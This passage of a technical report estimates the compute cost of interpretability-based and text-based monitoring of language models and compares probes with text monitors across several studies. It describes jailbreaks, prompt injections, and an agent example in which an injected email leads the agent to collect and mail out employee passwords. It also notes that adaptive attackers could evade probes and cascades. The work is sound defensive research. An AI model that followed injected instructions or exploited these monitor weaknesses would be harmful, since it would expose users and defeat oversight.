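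Published accounts of other suites include little information about compute. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents SAEs for every layer of seven models from Alibaba, but its description of the training omits the compute and the number of tokens. The dimensions of the SAEs allow a partial estimate. For Qwen3.5-27B, one set of SAEs on the residual stream has about 54 billion parameters, twice as many as the model. Training them on 8 billion tokens would take about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or around 1,450 H100-hours at half of peak speed. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares Qwen-Scope with both Google suites and with Llama Scope, a suite for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison covers the models, the training text and the places in each layer, but not the compute.

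*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that training a single SAE on Llama 3.2 1B, used to help choose which layer to use, took 7.91 hours on one Nvidia A800 chip with about 100 million tokens. If a separate SAE took as long for each of the model's 16 layers, the full set would need about 127 hours. At the same speed, training one SAE on 8 billion tokens would take 26 days, whereas Google trained a much wider SAE on that many tokens in about a day with eight chips. Training times from one project are therefore a poor basis for budgeting another, even when the tools look similar.

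### From a research suite to a monitor

None of these projects aimed to build a monitor with as little compute as possible. Google wanted to give outside researchers a tool for studying any layer, while a monitor for one kind of misuse might need only one SAE.

Training a 16,384-feature SAE on the residual stream after 20 layers of Gemma 2 9B takes 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, using 4 billion tokens like the others of its size. Running the text through those 20 layers takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, more than ten times as much. In the full suite, SAE training took the larger share because one set of forward passes supplied hundreds of SAEs. The total for the single SAE is about 0.008% of the model's training compute. An SAE with 131,072 features and 8 billion tokens would take about 0.025%.

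Someone also has to work out what the features mean, usually by collecting the passages that activate each feature most strongly and asking a language model to describe what they have in common. Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features, not counting the additional ones trained with different values of λ. If a model with 70 billion parameters read 1,000 tokens of examples for each, it would use about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 6% of the compute used to build the suite. An operator who needs only a few features can search for those that respond to labelled examples of misuse, without interpreting the rest.

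The models in these accounts are also small, with 35 billion parameters at most, and developers of the largest commercial models haven't published comparable figures. The cost need not take up a larger share of training compute as models grow, however. The same formula applies to training a dictionary and training a model, so the share is:

(dictionary parameters / model parameters) × (dictionary tokens / model tokens)

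A set of dictionaries with twice as many parameters as the model, trained on a thousandth as many tokens, would take 0.2% of the model's training compute, whatever the model's size. The share would rise if larger models needed disproportionately more features, or if their features took more text to learn.

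## The cost of tracing one output to its internal causes

Once a developer has transcoders, using them to explain an answer takes further compute. Depending on the method, explaining one answer can take a tenth of a forward pass or several hundred thousand forward passes. Researchers use the word "attribution" both for tracing an output to components inside the model and for the separate problem of tracing it to the training examples that influenced it.

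### Swapping one component at a time

Activation patching is the most direct method, and it needs two prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use pairs such as "City: Barcelona, Country:", which a model should complete with "Spain", and the same text with "Beijing", which should lead to "China". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the activations.
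2. Run the Barcelona prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation at one token with its value from the Beijing prompt.
3. Measure how much less likely "Spain" has become.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for every other component and token.

A large change means that the component helped to produce "Spain". If L is a score for the output, such as the negative logarithm of the probability of "Spain", the effect of a component n is:

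effect of n = L(Barcelona prompt with n taken from Beijing) − L(Barcelona prompt)

Every swap needs its own forward pass. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, each with 16 attention heads (parts of the attention step that work in parallel) and one feed-forward block. That makes 17 components per layer, so a 1,000-token prompt allows 1,000 × 42 × 17, or 714,000, swaps. Running them all would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or more than seven hours on an H100 at half its peak speed. Software could reuse the results for earlier layers and earlier tokens, which a swap can't affect. This would cut the time to roughly a quarter, but one output would still take almost two hours.

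The count is far higher for smaller components. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B, an older Google DeepMind model, has 2.7 billion places to swap a single neuron in a prompt of 1,024 tokens. A result from one pair of prompts may be a fluke, so researchers often average over many pairs, such as the 120 in one of the paper's test sets, and each pair adds more compute.

### Estimating every swap from one gradient

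Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the swaps at once. It relies on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score L changes as each number in an activation changes. The method multiplies that rate by the size of the swap:

estimated effect of n = (n on the Beijing prompt − n on the Barcelona prompt) · ∂L/∂n

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. A single backward pass gives ∂L/∂n for every component, so the estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Attribution can skip the half of the backward pass that training uses to adjust the parameters, so the total compute is about that of three forward passes. For the 1,000-token example, that takes around a tenth of a second on the same H100.

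The software must keep the activations from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them, so an operator would normally replay the text on a separate system.

The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate throughout the swap. Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which this assumption hides important components, one of which is saturated attention. The weight that one token gives another follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a swap moves the input to that curve from 6 to −6. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, but the fall estimated from the gradient is only 0.03 because the curve is so flat at 6. To correct this, the researchers recalculate the attention weights and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. This recalculation takes less compute than two forward passes for all components combined.

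The other error comes from effects that nearly cancel. A component might raise the score by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is a reduction of 9.9, an error of 10%, the estimated total is only 0.1. The remedy is to repeat the backward pass for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and average the absolute values of the estimates. This adds one backward pass per layer, or about half that if the software reuses intermediate results.

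Attribution patching with both corrections is called AtP\*. On Gemma 2 9B, it would take the compute of up to 47 forward passes, or about 27 with reuse. Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on open research models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most influential components with less compute than any of the alternatives they tried, and AtP\* improved on it, missing only a small minority of components. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for single pairs of prompts. Over many pairs, the cancellations tend to average out, so the extra backward passes are less useful.

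After estimating each component's effect, researchers usually run real swaps on the components that rank highest. Checking the top 1,000 takes 1,000 forward passes, far more than the estimate did. These checks identify false positives, but they miss any important component that ranked too low to be checked. To account for those, researchers swap random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large a missed effect could plausibly be.

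A more basic difficulty in a live service is that the comparison needs a second prompt, and users send only one. To find out how a child's age affected the advice on aspirin, an investigator could change "six-year-old" to "sixty-year-old". Changing "aspirin" to another drug would instead test how the choice of drug affected the advice. A person or another model has to choose the comparison for each request.

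### Building an attribution graph

Attribution graphs need only the original prompt. They also show the steps between the prompt and the answer, whereas patching gives a list of influential components. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an example in which researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

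Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build such a graph. The software runs the prompt once and uses the transcoders to list the active features. It replaces the output of each feed-forward step with the transcoder's prediction plus a correction for whatever the prediction missed, so the model's answer stays the same. It also freezes the attention weights at their values for this prompt, along with the factors that rescale activations between steps. After that, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and corrections:

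contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

One backward pass from feature t gives the contributions of everything before it. The software repeats this for every active feature and for the most likely output tokens. Unlike attribution patching, this gives exact contributions within the frozen model. However, because the attention weights are frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one token over another. The corrections also appear in the graph as causes that nobody can interpret.

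The compute required grows in proportion to the number of active features. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders have around a hundred active features per token, so a complete graph for 1,000 tokens would need about 100,000 backward passes. Each pass takes less compute than a full one because the calculation stops at every feed-forward step, but the total is still very large.

Memory also limits tracing. A table of contributions among 100,000 features has 10 billion entries, which take up 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents open software that lets users limit the number of features for this reason. The software also loads the transcoders' decoders from disk only when it uses them. This made it possible to trace models with up to 14 billion parameters on one GPU, whereas earlier open software had handled at most 2 billion.

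The *circuit-tracer* listing on the Python Package Index gives a default limit of 7,500 features, processed in batches of 256. At 100 features per token, a 75-token prompt would reach that limit. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs from Gemma 2 2B to judge whether generated code is correct, sets the limit at 8,192 features and skips prompts longer than 550 characters.

Limiting the graph works because most features hardly affect the output. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output and trace back only from the features with the most influence, which avoids many of the backward passes. Pruning a finished graph doesn't save this compute, but it makes the graph easier to read. It typically removes about 90% of the features and 99.8% of the connections, while reducing the behaviour that the graph explains by around 20%. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections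 can still remain.

### Chip time and reading time

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that, with the 7,500-feature limit, computing a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version. At $3 per GPU-hour, two minutes cost 10 cents. A researcher studying one answer can easily afford that, but a service with a million requests a day would pay $100,000 a day to trace one token from each.

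Better software has reduced the compute needed for tracing. *ADAG* (2026) reports tracing 10,000 maths examples on Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four GPUs, or nearly 9 GPU-seconds per example. The method computes gradients in larger batches, avoids repeating a calculation for each layer and processes several examples at once. Even at that speed, the same service would need 100 GPUs running around the clock.

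A graph usually explains the choice of a single token, so explaining a whole answer multiplies these figures by the number of tokens. At 9 GPU-seconds per token, a 300-token answer would take about 45 minutes of GPU time. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) reduces the number of graphs by building one for each step of a model's written reasoning, but a long solution can still need dozens. Timings also vary widely between kinds of model. In *DifFRACT* (2026), tracing the image generator FLUX.1[dev] took an average of 46 minutes per graph on one A100.

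Tracing an output is likely to take more compute in larger models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that the compute for this kind of work "can grow very large", especially for bigger models. It suggests that users consider transcoders with about 16,000 features per layer over those with 262,000, although the wider ones allow a richer analysis.

For now, people's time probably costs more than the compute. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding a graph took a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words. Someone has to look up what each feature responds to, group related features, and test the resulting explanation by changing features and running the model again. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that this work gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

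Several groups want to automate the reading of attribution graphs. *ADAG* uses language models to write and test descriptions of what the parts of a graph do, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features to reduce the work of labelling them. Ameisen and colleagues had also tried automatic grouping, but found no single method that covered all the cases they needed. Automation also replaces hours of reading with extra language-model calls, which count towards the total compute.

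### Putting activations into words

Instead of building the graph, an investigator can use an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to take activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain their own activations, and report that these oracles matched or beat existing interpretability methods on auditing tests.

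The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder token for each activation. The oracle processes the prompt in one forward pass, during which the software adds each activation, scaled to a matching size, to its placeholder's vector after the second layer. The oracle then writes its answer with one more pass per token. If the oracle is a copy of the monitored model, an exchange of 100 tokens takes a tenth of the compute of a forward pass over a 1,000-token conversation. A yes-or-no question needs almost no decoding. Asking about the activations of all 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 placeholders, so the oracle would use as much compute as a text monitor the size of the monitored model.

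Several activations may still be better than one. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the usual training data and exercises, and proposes feeding in activations from multiple layers and tokens, among other changes. An oracle's answer might also be only a plausible guess. Even if it correctly reports that an activation contains the child's age, it doesn't show that the age affected the advice, so confirming a cause would still require patching.

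Gurnee and colleagues introduced Anthropic's Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. The lens measures the causal effects of activations on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts, to find the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", according to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026).

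Since these are averages, a developer should be able to calculate them once and reuse them without a backward pass for each request. If they form a table with one row for each word the model can produce, reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication. For Gemma 2 9B, which has a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, each layer read this way would add about 10% to the compute of a forward pass. An operator interested in only ten words would need ten rows, which take the same compute as ten single-layer probes. However, an average over many contexts may not hold for the one conversation under investigation.

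### Every request or only flagged ones

The table compares these methods on a 1,000-token text in Gemma 2 9B. The last column gives the share of requests an operator could analyse before the method added 1% to the service's compute, assuming all requests are about the same length. The figures for the oracle and the lens assume that the software captures activations while the model serves the request.

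| Method | Compute, in forward passes | Share that adds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens, ten words, one layer | 0.000004 | All |
| Jacobian lens, every word, one layer | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| Activation oracle, one 100-token exchange | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| Attribution patching | 3 | 1 in 300 |
| AtP\*, without checking by real swaps | Up to 47 | 1 in 4,700 |
| Attribution graph, 7,500 features | Up to 7,500 | 1 in 750,000 |
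| Activation patching, all 714,000 swaps | 714,000 | 1 in 71 million |

Only a lens limited to a few words uses so little compute that running it on every request is an easy decision. A developer could also ask an oracle one short question about each request, which would add about 10% more compute. A text monitor with 4 billion parameters adds 43%, but it reads the whole conversation, while the oracle would receive only a few activations.

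Attribution patching on every request would roughly quadruple the compute needed to process the text, and each request would need a second prompt for comparison. It makes more sense for requests that a probe or text monitor has already flagged. If one request in 1,000 were flagged, attribution patching would add about 0.3% to the total compute for processing text.

Attribution graphs suit far fewer cases, and the time people need to read them is a tighter limit than compute. At a million requests a day, tracing one in 100,000 would produce ten graphs a day. Reading them at three hours each would take about four people working full time. If the results were like those on Claude 3.5 Haiku, only two or three of the ten would give a satisfying explanation.

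## Controlled comparisons of probes with text monitors

Tracing suits a few flagged requests, so probes and text monitors do most of the checking of ordinary traffic. Comparing how much misuse each catches requires running both on the same conversations. In studies that have done this, a good probe comes close to a small text monitor and adds almost no compute, though text monitors still tend to separate harmful from harmless text somewhat better.

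Most of these studies report AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

### What size of text monitor a probe can replace

Using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a text monitor to check the traffic of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the service, which gave Anthropic a reason to look for a cheaper method. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares probes with text monitors of several sizes at recognising prompts that ask for help with biological weapons.

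The monitored model was the largest in a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models. Four smaller models from the family served as text monitors, which take about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the largest model's compute to run. The researchers trained every monitor on the same 70,000 or so prompts, half of them harmful. Claude 3.5 models wrote these prompts and disguised many of them with ciphers, translations or jailbreak templates. The harmful part of the test set had about 4,000 prompts, some with disguises not used in training, and another 2,500 from people who had tried to break an earlier safeguard.

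An ordinary AUROC gives little information about how a monitor performs when it may flag only a tiny share of harmless prompts, as a public service requires. The researchers therefore measured detection at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as 1% to 10%.

The best probes ranked between the 2% and 9% text monitors. One of them scores every token, keeps a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token, and outputs the highest value the average reaches. Suppose a 10,000-token prompt contains ten dangerous tokens that score 0.9, and the rest score 0.1. The moving average rises to about 0.9 within those ten tokens, while an average over the whole prompt stays at about 0.1. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest text monitor.

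Retraining a copy of the model's last layer worked better still. The researchers trained it to answer "harmful" or "not" to a short question added after the prompt. The earlier layers were unchanged, so the monitor could reuse their results. This classifier slightly outperformed the text monitor that uses 25% of the model's compute. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further improvement.

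The compute figures in this study are less certain than the accuracy figures. Anthropic keeps the model's dimensions confidential, so Cunningham and colleagues give only illustrative values of 0.1% of the model's compute for a probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer. The probe value is probably far too high, since a single-layer probe on Gemma 2 9B adds only 0.00004%. The retrained-layer value seems plausible, because it could consist of 3% for processing the added question and 1.25% for one layer out of 80.

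### Cascades at equal compute

For an operator, it is fairer to compare how much misuse each arrangement catches with the same amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with cascades in which the second monitor was the largest model itself, trained as a classifier. Each first monitor dismissed the prompts it scored as safe and passed on the rest. They calculated the compute with the usual cascade formula, counting only harmless prompts because harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic. With a budget of 5% of the monitored model's compute, a first monitor that uses more compute leaves less for the second. The last column below follows from the study's assumed compute figures.

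| First monitor | Accuracy on its own | Assumed compute | Harmless prompts the second monitor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | Between the 2% and 9% text monitors | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Smallest text monitor | Lowest of the text monitors | 0.6% | 4.4% |
| Next text monitor | Below the moving-average probe | 2% | 3% |
| One retrained layer | Slightly above the 25% text monitor | 4.25% | 0.75% |
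| Third text monitor | Above the moving-average probe | 9% | None |

The moving-average probe gave the best results at budgets below 5%, and the retrained layer generally did better at higher budgets. Both beat the smaller text monitors at every budget, and both could cut compute to less than a tenth of what the largest model needs on its own, with little loss of accuracy. Using a realistic value for the probe instead of the assumed 0.1% would hardly change this, since the second monitor could then check 5% of harmless prompts instead of 4.9%.

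Some cascades were slightly more accurate than the largest model alone. The researchers think this is because the two monitors make different mistakes, so the first dismisses some harmless prompts that the second would have flagged.

McKenzie and colleagues found smaller savings from cascades when monitoring for high-stakes conversations. Their probes performed about as well as medium-sized text monitors with roughly a millionth of the compute. That ratio is consistent with the formulas, which give about 33,000 FLOPs per token for an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B, 16 billion for a text monitor with 8 billion parameters, and 140 billion for one with 70 billion. But a cascade of a probe and a text monitor still needed a third to a half of the compute of the text monitors it matched. If the cascade used the same text monitor it was compared with, that monitor must have processed between a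 third and a half of the conversations.

The difference between two or three times and more than ten times comes partly from the tasks. Prompts about biological weapons are rare, and a probe can rule out most other traffic with high confidence. High-stakes conversations are common in ordinary chatbot use, and it is often debatable whether a conversation is high-stakes, so more of them need a second check.

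### Spending more only on hard inputs

A cascade can also consist entirely of probes. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) observe that most requests are harmless, so a text monitor that runs on all of them uses most of its compute on easy cases. A linear probe, however, can't use more compute on difficult cases. Their classifier starts as a linear probe and adds terms when its prediction is uncertain.

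A linear probe adds up separate pieces of evidence. It can't represent two signs that matter only in combination. The extra terms can, because they multiply values in the activation together. If z is the average activation over the prompt, the score is:

score = b + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · z)ᵏ

The first two terms are the linear probe, with learned weights w and a constant b. For each degree k = 2, 3 and so on, the classifier then computes several weighted sums of the activation using learned vectors uₖᵣ, raises each to the power k, multiplies it by a learned number λₖᵣ and adds the results. The degree-2 term captures pairs of values, and the degree-3 term captures groups of three.

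The researchers train the linear probe first, freeze it, and then train one degree at a time, so each shorter version is a working classifier. In use, the software converts the score into a probability after every term and stops once the probability is close enough to 0 or 1. With a cut-off of 0.1, it stops if the probability of harm is below 10% or above 90%, and otherwise computes the next term.

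Oldfield and colleagues tested this on four open models with up to 30 billion parameters, using WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to evade safeguards. For some categories of harm on some models, the extra terms improved accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe and up to 6% over small neural networks of the same size. Stopping early kept the full classifier's accuracy and used only slightly more parameters, on average, than the linear probe.

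For an operator, the improvement in accuracy matters more than the compute saved by stopping early, which is negligible. Suppose the classifier runs on Gemma 3 27B and each degree uses 64 weighted sums. Four extra degrees then take about 2.8 million FLOPs once per prompt, whereas the model needs about 54 billion FLOPs for every token.

The paper's main results compare the classifier with other ways of reading activations. They show that better probes are possible, but not that one can replace a text monitor. Oldfield and colleagues consider the two complementary and suggest that a text monitor could be the last stage, after all the terms of the polynomial. Early stopping would then save a meaningful amount of compute, because the text monitor would run less often.

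### Six monitors on one model's answers

Guan and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, testing four probes and two text monitors on answers written by Qwen2.5-32B. They trained the probes on activations from layer 48, using 20,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe from a public dataset. One text monitor was Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on the same examples. The other was the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which they used without further training.

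The 918 answers were responses to two kinds of jailbreak prompt, one asking the model to play an unscrupulous character and the other telling it not to refuse. Of these answers, 384 were harmful. The researchers used 89 of the 918 answers to set each monitor's threshold and tested the monitors on the other 829.

The comparisons count only the compute that a monitor adds to generating the answer, so they exclude the compute used to produce the activations that the probes read. The table gives this added compute and the accuracy at a threshold meant to flag 1% of safe answers.

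| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful answers caught | Safe answers flagged | Marginal FLOPs per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 89.6% | 3.9% | 2.3 million |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 73.7% | 2.5% | 10,000 |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 92.8% | 6.8% | 4.5 million |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 85.5% | 3.9% | 9.1 million |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 92.8% | 0.2% | 7.0 trillion |
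| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% | 2.1% | 3.4 trillion |

The text monitors lead only slightly on AUROC, but the difference in false alarms is much larger. The rolling probe and the fine-tuned text monitor caught the same share of harmful answers, but the probe flagged about 33 of the 483 safe test answers and the text monitor flagged one. Part of this gap may come from the thresholds, which the researchers had to set using only 51 safe answers. One false alarm in 51 is already a rate of about 2%, so no threshold could give a rate of exactly 1% on those answers.

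The fine-tuned monitor raises fewer false alarms but adds about a quarter to the compute that Qwen2.5-32B needs for the same text. A cascade in which the rolling probe sent Qwen3Guard every answer it flagged would avoid most of that, adding only about 0.8% to the model's compute on safe answers. It would still miss the 7.2% of harmful answers that the probe failed to flag.

The ranking changed when the monitors had to flag harmful answers while the model was still writing. Guan and colleagues scored the text after every 32 characters and counted a safe answer as a false alarm if any score crossed the threshold. The rolling probe caught 91.3% of harmful answers and flagged 1.7% of safe ones, the fewest of any monitor. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% and flagged 5.8%, and it typically flagged a harmful answer 3% of the way through, compared with 14% for the probe. The fine-tuned text monitor, nearly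 perfect on finished answers, caught only 57.5% of harmful answers and flagged 16.3% of safe ones.

The test included only 172 safe answers, so the difference between the probe and Qwen3Guard is about seven false alarms. The results therefore support using either on unfinished text, but they don't establish which would disturb fewer users of a real service.

### When the activations come from a replay

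Guan and colleagues then tested the same probes on answers from two smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons before it answers. They replayed each conversation through Qwen2.5-32B to obtain activations. The table compares AUROC in each case.

| Monitor | Answers from Qwen2.5-32B | Answers from the 1.5B model | Answers from the 4B reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
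| Mean probe | 0.982 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.887 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 0.968 | 0.955 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.916 |

The mean probe, the most accurate probe on the larger model's own answers, lost far more accuracy on the new answers than the others. The rolling probe lost about as much as Qwen3Guard. Replay therefore doesn't necessarily make a probe much less accurate, and since Qwen3Guard also did worse, some of the drop is probably because the new answers were harder to judge.

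The replay takes about four times as much compute as the fine-tuned text monitor, and stopping at layer 48 of 64 would save only about a quarter of the replay's compute. For the reasoning model, the replay also included the hidden reasoning, which the text monitors didn't see. Both text monitors were still more accurate than the probes.

The researchers also tried to predict harmful answers from the reasoning alone, using 1,250 responses from the reasoning model. The rolling probe reached an AUROC of 0.696 on replayed activations, compared with 0.672 for the fine-tuned text monitor and 0.649 for Qwen3Guard reading the same reasoning as text. When the task was to tell harmful from safe answers to the same prompt, the probe scored 0.597 and the text monitors scored 0.708 and 0.798. Access to the reasoning helped, but the probe had no consistent advantage over the text monitors.

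Replay also removed the probe's advantage when the researchers used monitors to block answers. The role-playing jailbreak still worked 18.5% of the time on a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B with extra safety training. Blocking flagged answers reduced this to 2.2% with either the rolling probe or Qwen3Guard. For the other jailbreak, the rate fell from 9.6% to 3.5% with the probe and 1.6% with Qwen3Guard, which also flagged fewer safe answers. Qwen3Guard was therefore at least as effective as the probe and, with replay, took an eighth of the compute.

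A company that builds a product on another developer's model and receives only text would face the same problem. To use a probe, it would have to replay every conversation through an open model, and a small text monitor would usually take less compute than that.

### Text monitors that reread the history

Text monitors also need a lot of compute to monitor agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by calling tools such as email and web search. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested text monitors on about 6,200 records of agents at work. Some records contain decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. Others contain prompt injections, in which the agent reads a malicious instruction in a tool's output, such as an email, and may follow it.

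In one example with 72 messages, the agent drafts an email asking employees for their passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor that sees only one message at a time could easily take the draft for routine office work. It can reread the whole history at every step instead, but then it has to process far more text. The benchmark's formula for the cost of one record is:

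cost = input price × tokens read + output price × samples × tokens written

Both token counts are totals across all the checks the monitor makes, and the number of samples is how many times it answers at each check. Pramod and colleagues averaged five samples for most of their monitors.

If all 72 messages had 100 tokens each, a monitor that read each message once would process 7,200 tokens. A monitor that reread the whole history after every message would process 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 72), or 262,800 tokens, which is 36.5 times as many. Checking after every second message would roughly halve the larger total. A task with twice as many messages would need almost four times as much rereading, because the total grows roughly with the square of the number of messages.

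A text monitor with 4 billion parameters that read this record once would add about 6% to the compute of an agent with 70 billion parameters. Rereading the record after every message would add more than 200%. Caching the monitor's keys and values would reduce this to around 6%, as long as each new check only added text to the end of the previous one, but the server would have to keep the cache in memory while the agent worked.

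When Gemma 4 26B judged each of the agent's messages in isolation, it caught 78% of decomposition attacks and 82% of prompt injections, at a false positive rate of no more than 10%. Giving it the history raised these detection rates to 94% and nearly 100%.

Seeing the full history can make up for using a smaller model. On the main set of decomposition attacks, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 monitor with the full history reached an AUROC of 0.941, while a 27-billion-parameter version that saw single messages reached 0.930. But on the 72-message example, the small monitor would need at least 2.7 times as much compute as the large one if it reread the history at every new message. With caching, it would need about a thirteenth of the compute the large one would need to read the whole record once.

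A text monitor uses even more compute when it writes out its reasoning before each score, and Pramod and colleagues found that this doesn't always improve detection. With one prompt, reasoning increased a Qwen3.6 monitor's output from 235 to 23,573 tokens per record. Across four pairs of prompts, it multiplied that model's output by 38 to 113 and slightly lowered its AUROC every time. With Gemma 4, it multiplied the output by 49 to 80 and raised AUROC by 0.013 to 0.036.

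A probe avoids the rereading because the agent's attention step has already brought information from earlier messages into each new activation. The compute a probe needs therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the record. This benchmark covers only monitors that read text, so it doesn't show whether a probe would recognise a task split into innocent steps.

### Why the rankings change between studies

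The mean probe was the most accurate of the four probes in the Qwen experiments, but Anthropic's mean probe did worse than a text monitor that used 0.6% of the model's compute. Text length may explain much of this difference. The Qwen conversations averaged 442 tokens, and Cunningham and colleagues note that averaging over a long prompt can obscure the dangerous part. A probe that does well on short conversations therefore needs separate testing on long ones, which Google has since done with Gemini.

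Text monitors can be just as inconsistent. Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.996 on the jailbroken answers, but an 8-billion-parameter version had only 0.634 on prompt injections. Pramod and colleagues explain that such monitors check text against a list of harmful topics, and that no topic covers an assistant obeying an instruction its user never gave. The wording of a monitor's instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. Gemma 4's AUROC on prompt injections was 0.521, hardly better than guessing, when it was told to judge the intent behind the whole conversation, but 0.985 when it was told to judge the agent's latest action, given the same history.

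The choice of test data can also reverse a result. Anthropic's retrained layer made larger errors than equally capable text monitors on examples resembling its training data, and did comparatively well only on unfamiliar ones. A study without unfamiliar examples would have ranked it lower. The text monitors might also have done better with more training, because Cunningham and colleagues trained each one on an amount of general text proportional to its size, and developers often train small models on more text than that. The finding that a probe matches a text monitor 2% of the model's size therefore applies only to those monitors and that task.

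Neither Anthropic's 2025 study nor the Qwen experiments tested attackers who knew about the monitor and adapted to it. The jailbreaks in Anthropic's study were written to attack different models with a different safeguard. A probe could be easier to evade than these results suggest, in part because it sits inside the model under attack. A cascade makes such a weakness more serious, because an attacker who finds wording that the probe scores as harmless also avoids the second monitor.

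## Google's tests on long and unfamiliar inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. This commercial model accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for an entire code repository. The simplest probe missed 99% of these requests in very long prompts. A redesigned probe missed 3%, although the researchers had trained it only on short prompts.

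Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard for any monitor to detect, because they can look much like requests from people defending a network, and both resemble everyday programming questions.

### Training data and test data

The probes use activations from one layer, halfway through the model. The published breakdown lists 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several messages. The researchers say they also trained on harmless security questions, but the breakdown doesn't list them separately.

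The test data has nine groups. Two contain ordinary prompts, short and long. Two more contain "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach happened. Some are single messages and others are whole conversations. The remaining five groups are short attacks, long attacks, attacks that emerge over a conversation, known jailbreaks, and attacks that another model rewrote to get past the monitor.

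No prompt appears in both the training and test data. The researchers took ordinary training prompts from one Google product and ordinary test prompts from another, and they used long prompts, known jailbreaks and rewritten attacks only for testing. The long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all of which are public code that the researchers added around a short request.

Kramár and colleagues combine the nine error rates into one number:

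weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

The formula gives a weight of 50 to flagging ordinary prompts, 5 to missing attacks and 2 to flagging hard negatives. Flagging another 1% of short ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as missing another 10% of one group of attacks. The researchers chose these weights because real attacks are very rare, so a monitor that often flagged ordinary prompts would mostly disturb innocent users. They also used the formula to set each probe's threshold on a separate set of validation prompts.

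### Four ways to combine tokens

A mean linear probe scores every token and averages the results. If xⱼ is the activation of token j, w holds the learned weights and n is the number of tokens, then:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Harmless text dilutes this average, as Anthropic had already found, and 900,000 tokens of it can hide a short harmful request almost completely.

An attention probe can give the important tokens more weight. In Google's version, a small neural network first converts each activation into a shorter vector yⱼ of 100 numbers. Each of the probe's heads then has two learned vectors, q for deciding how much a token counts and v for scoring it:

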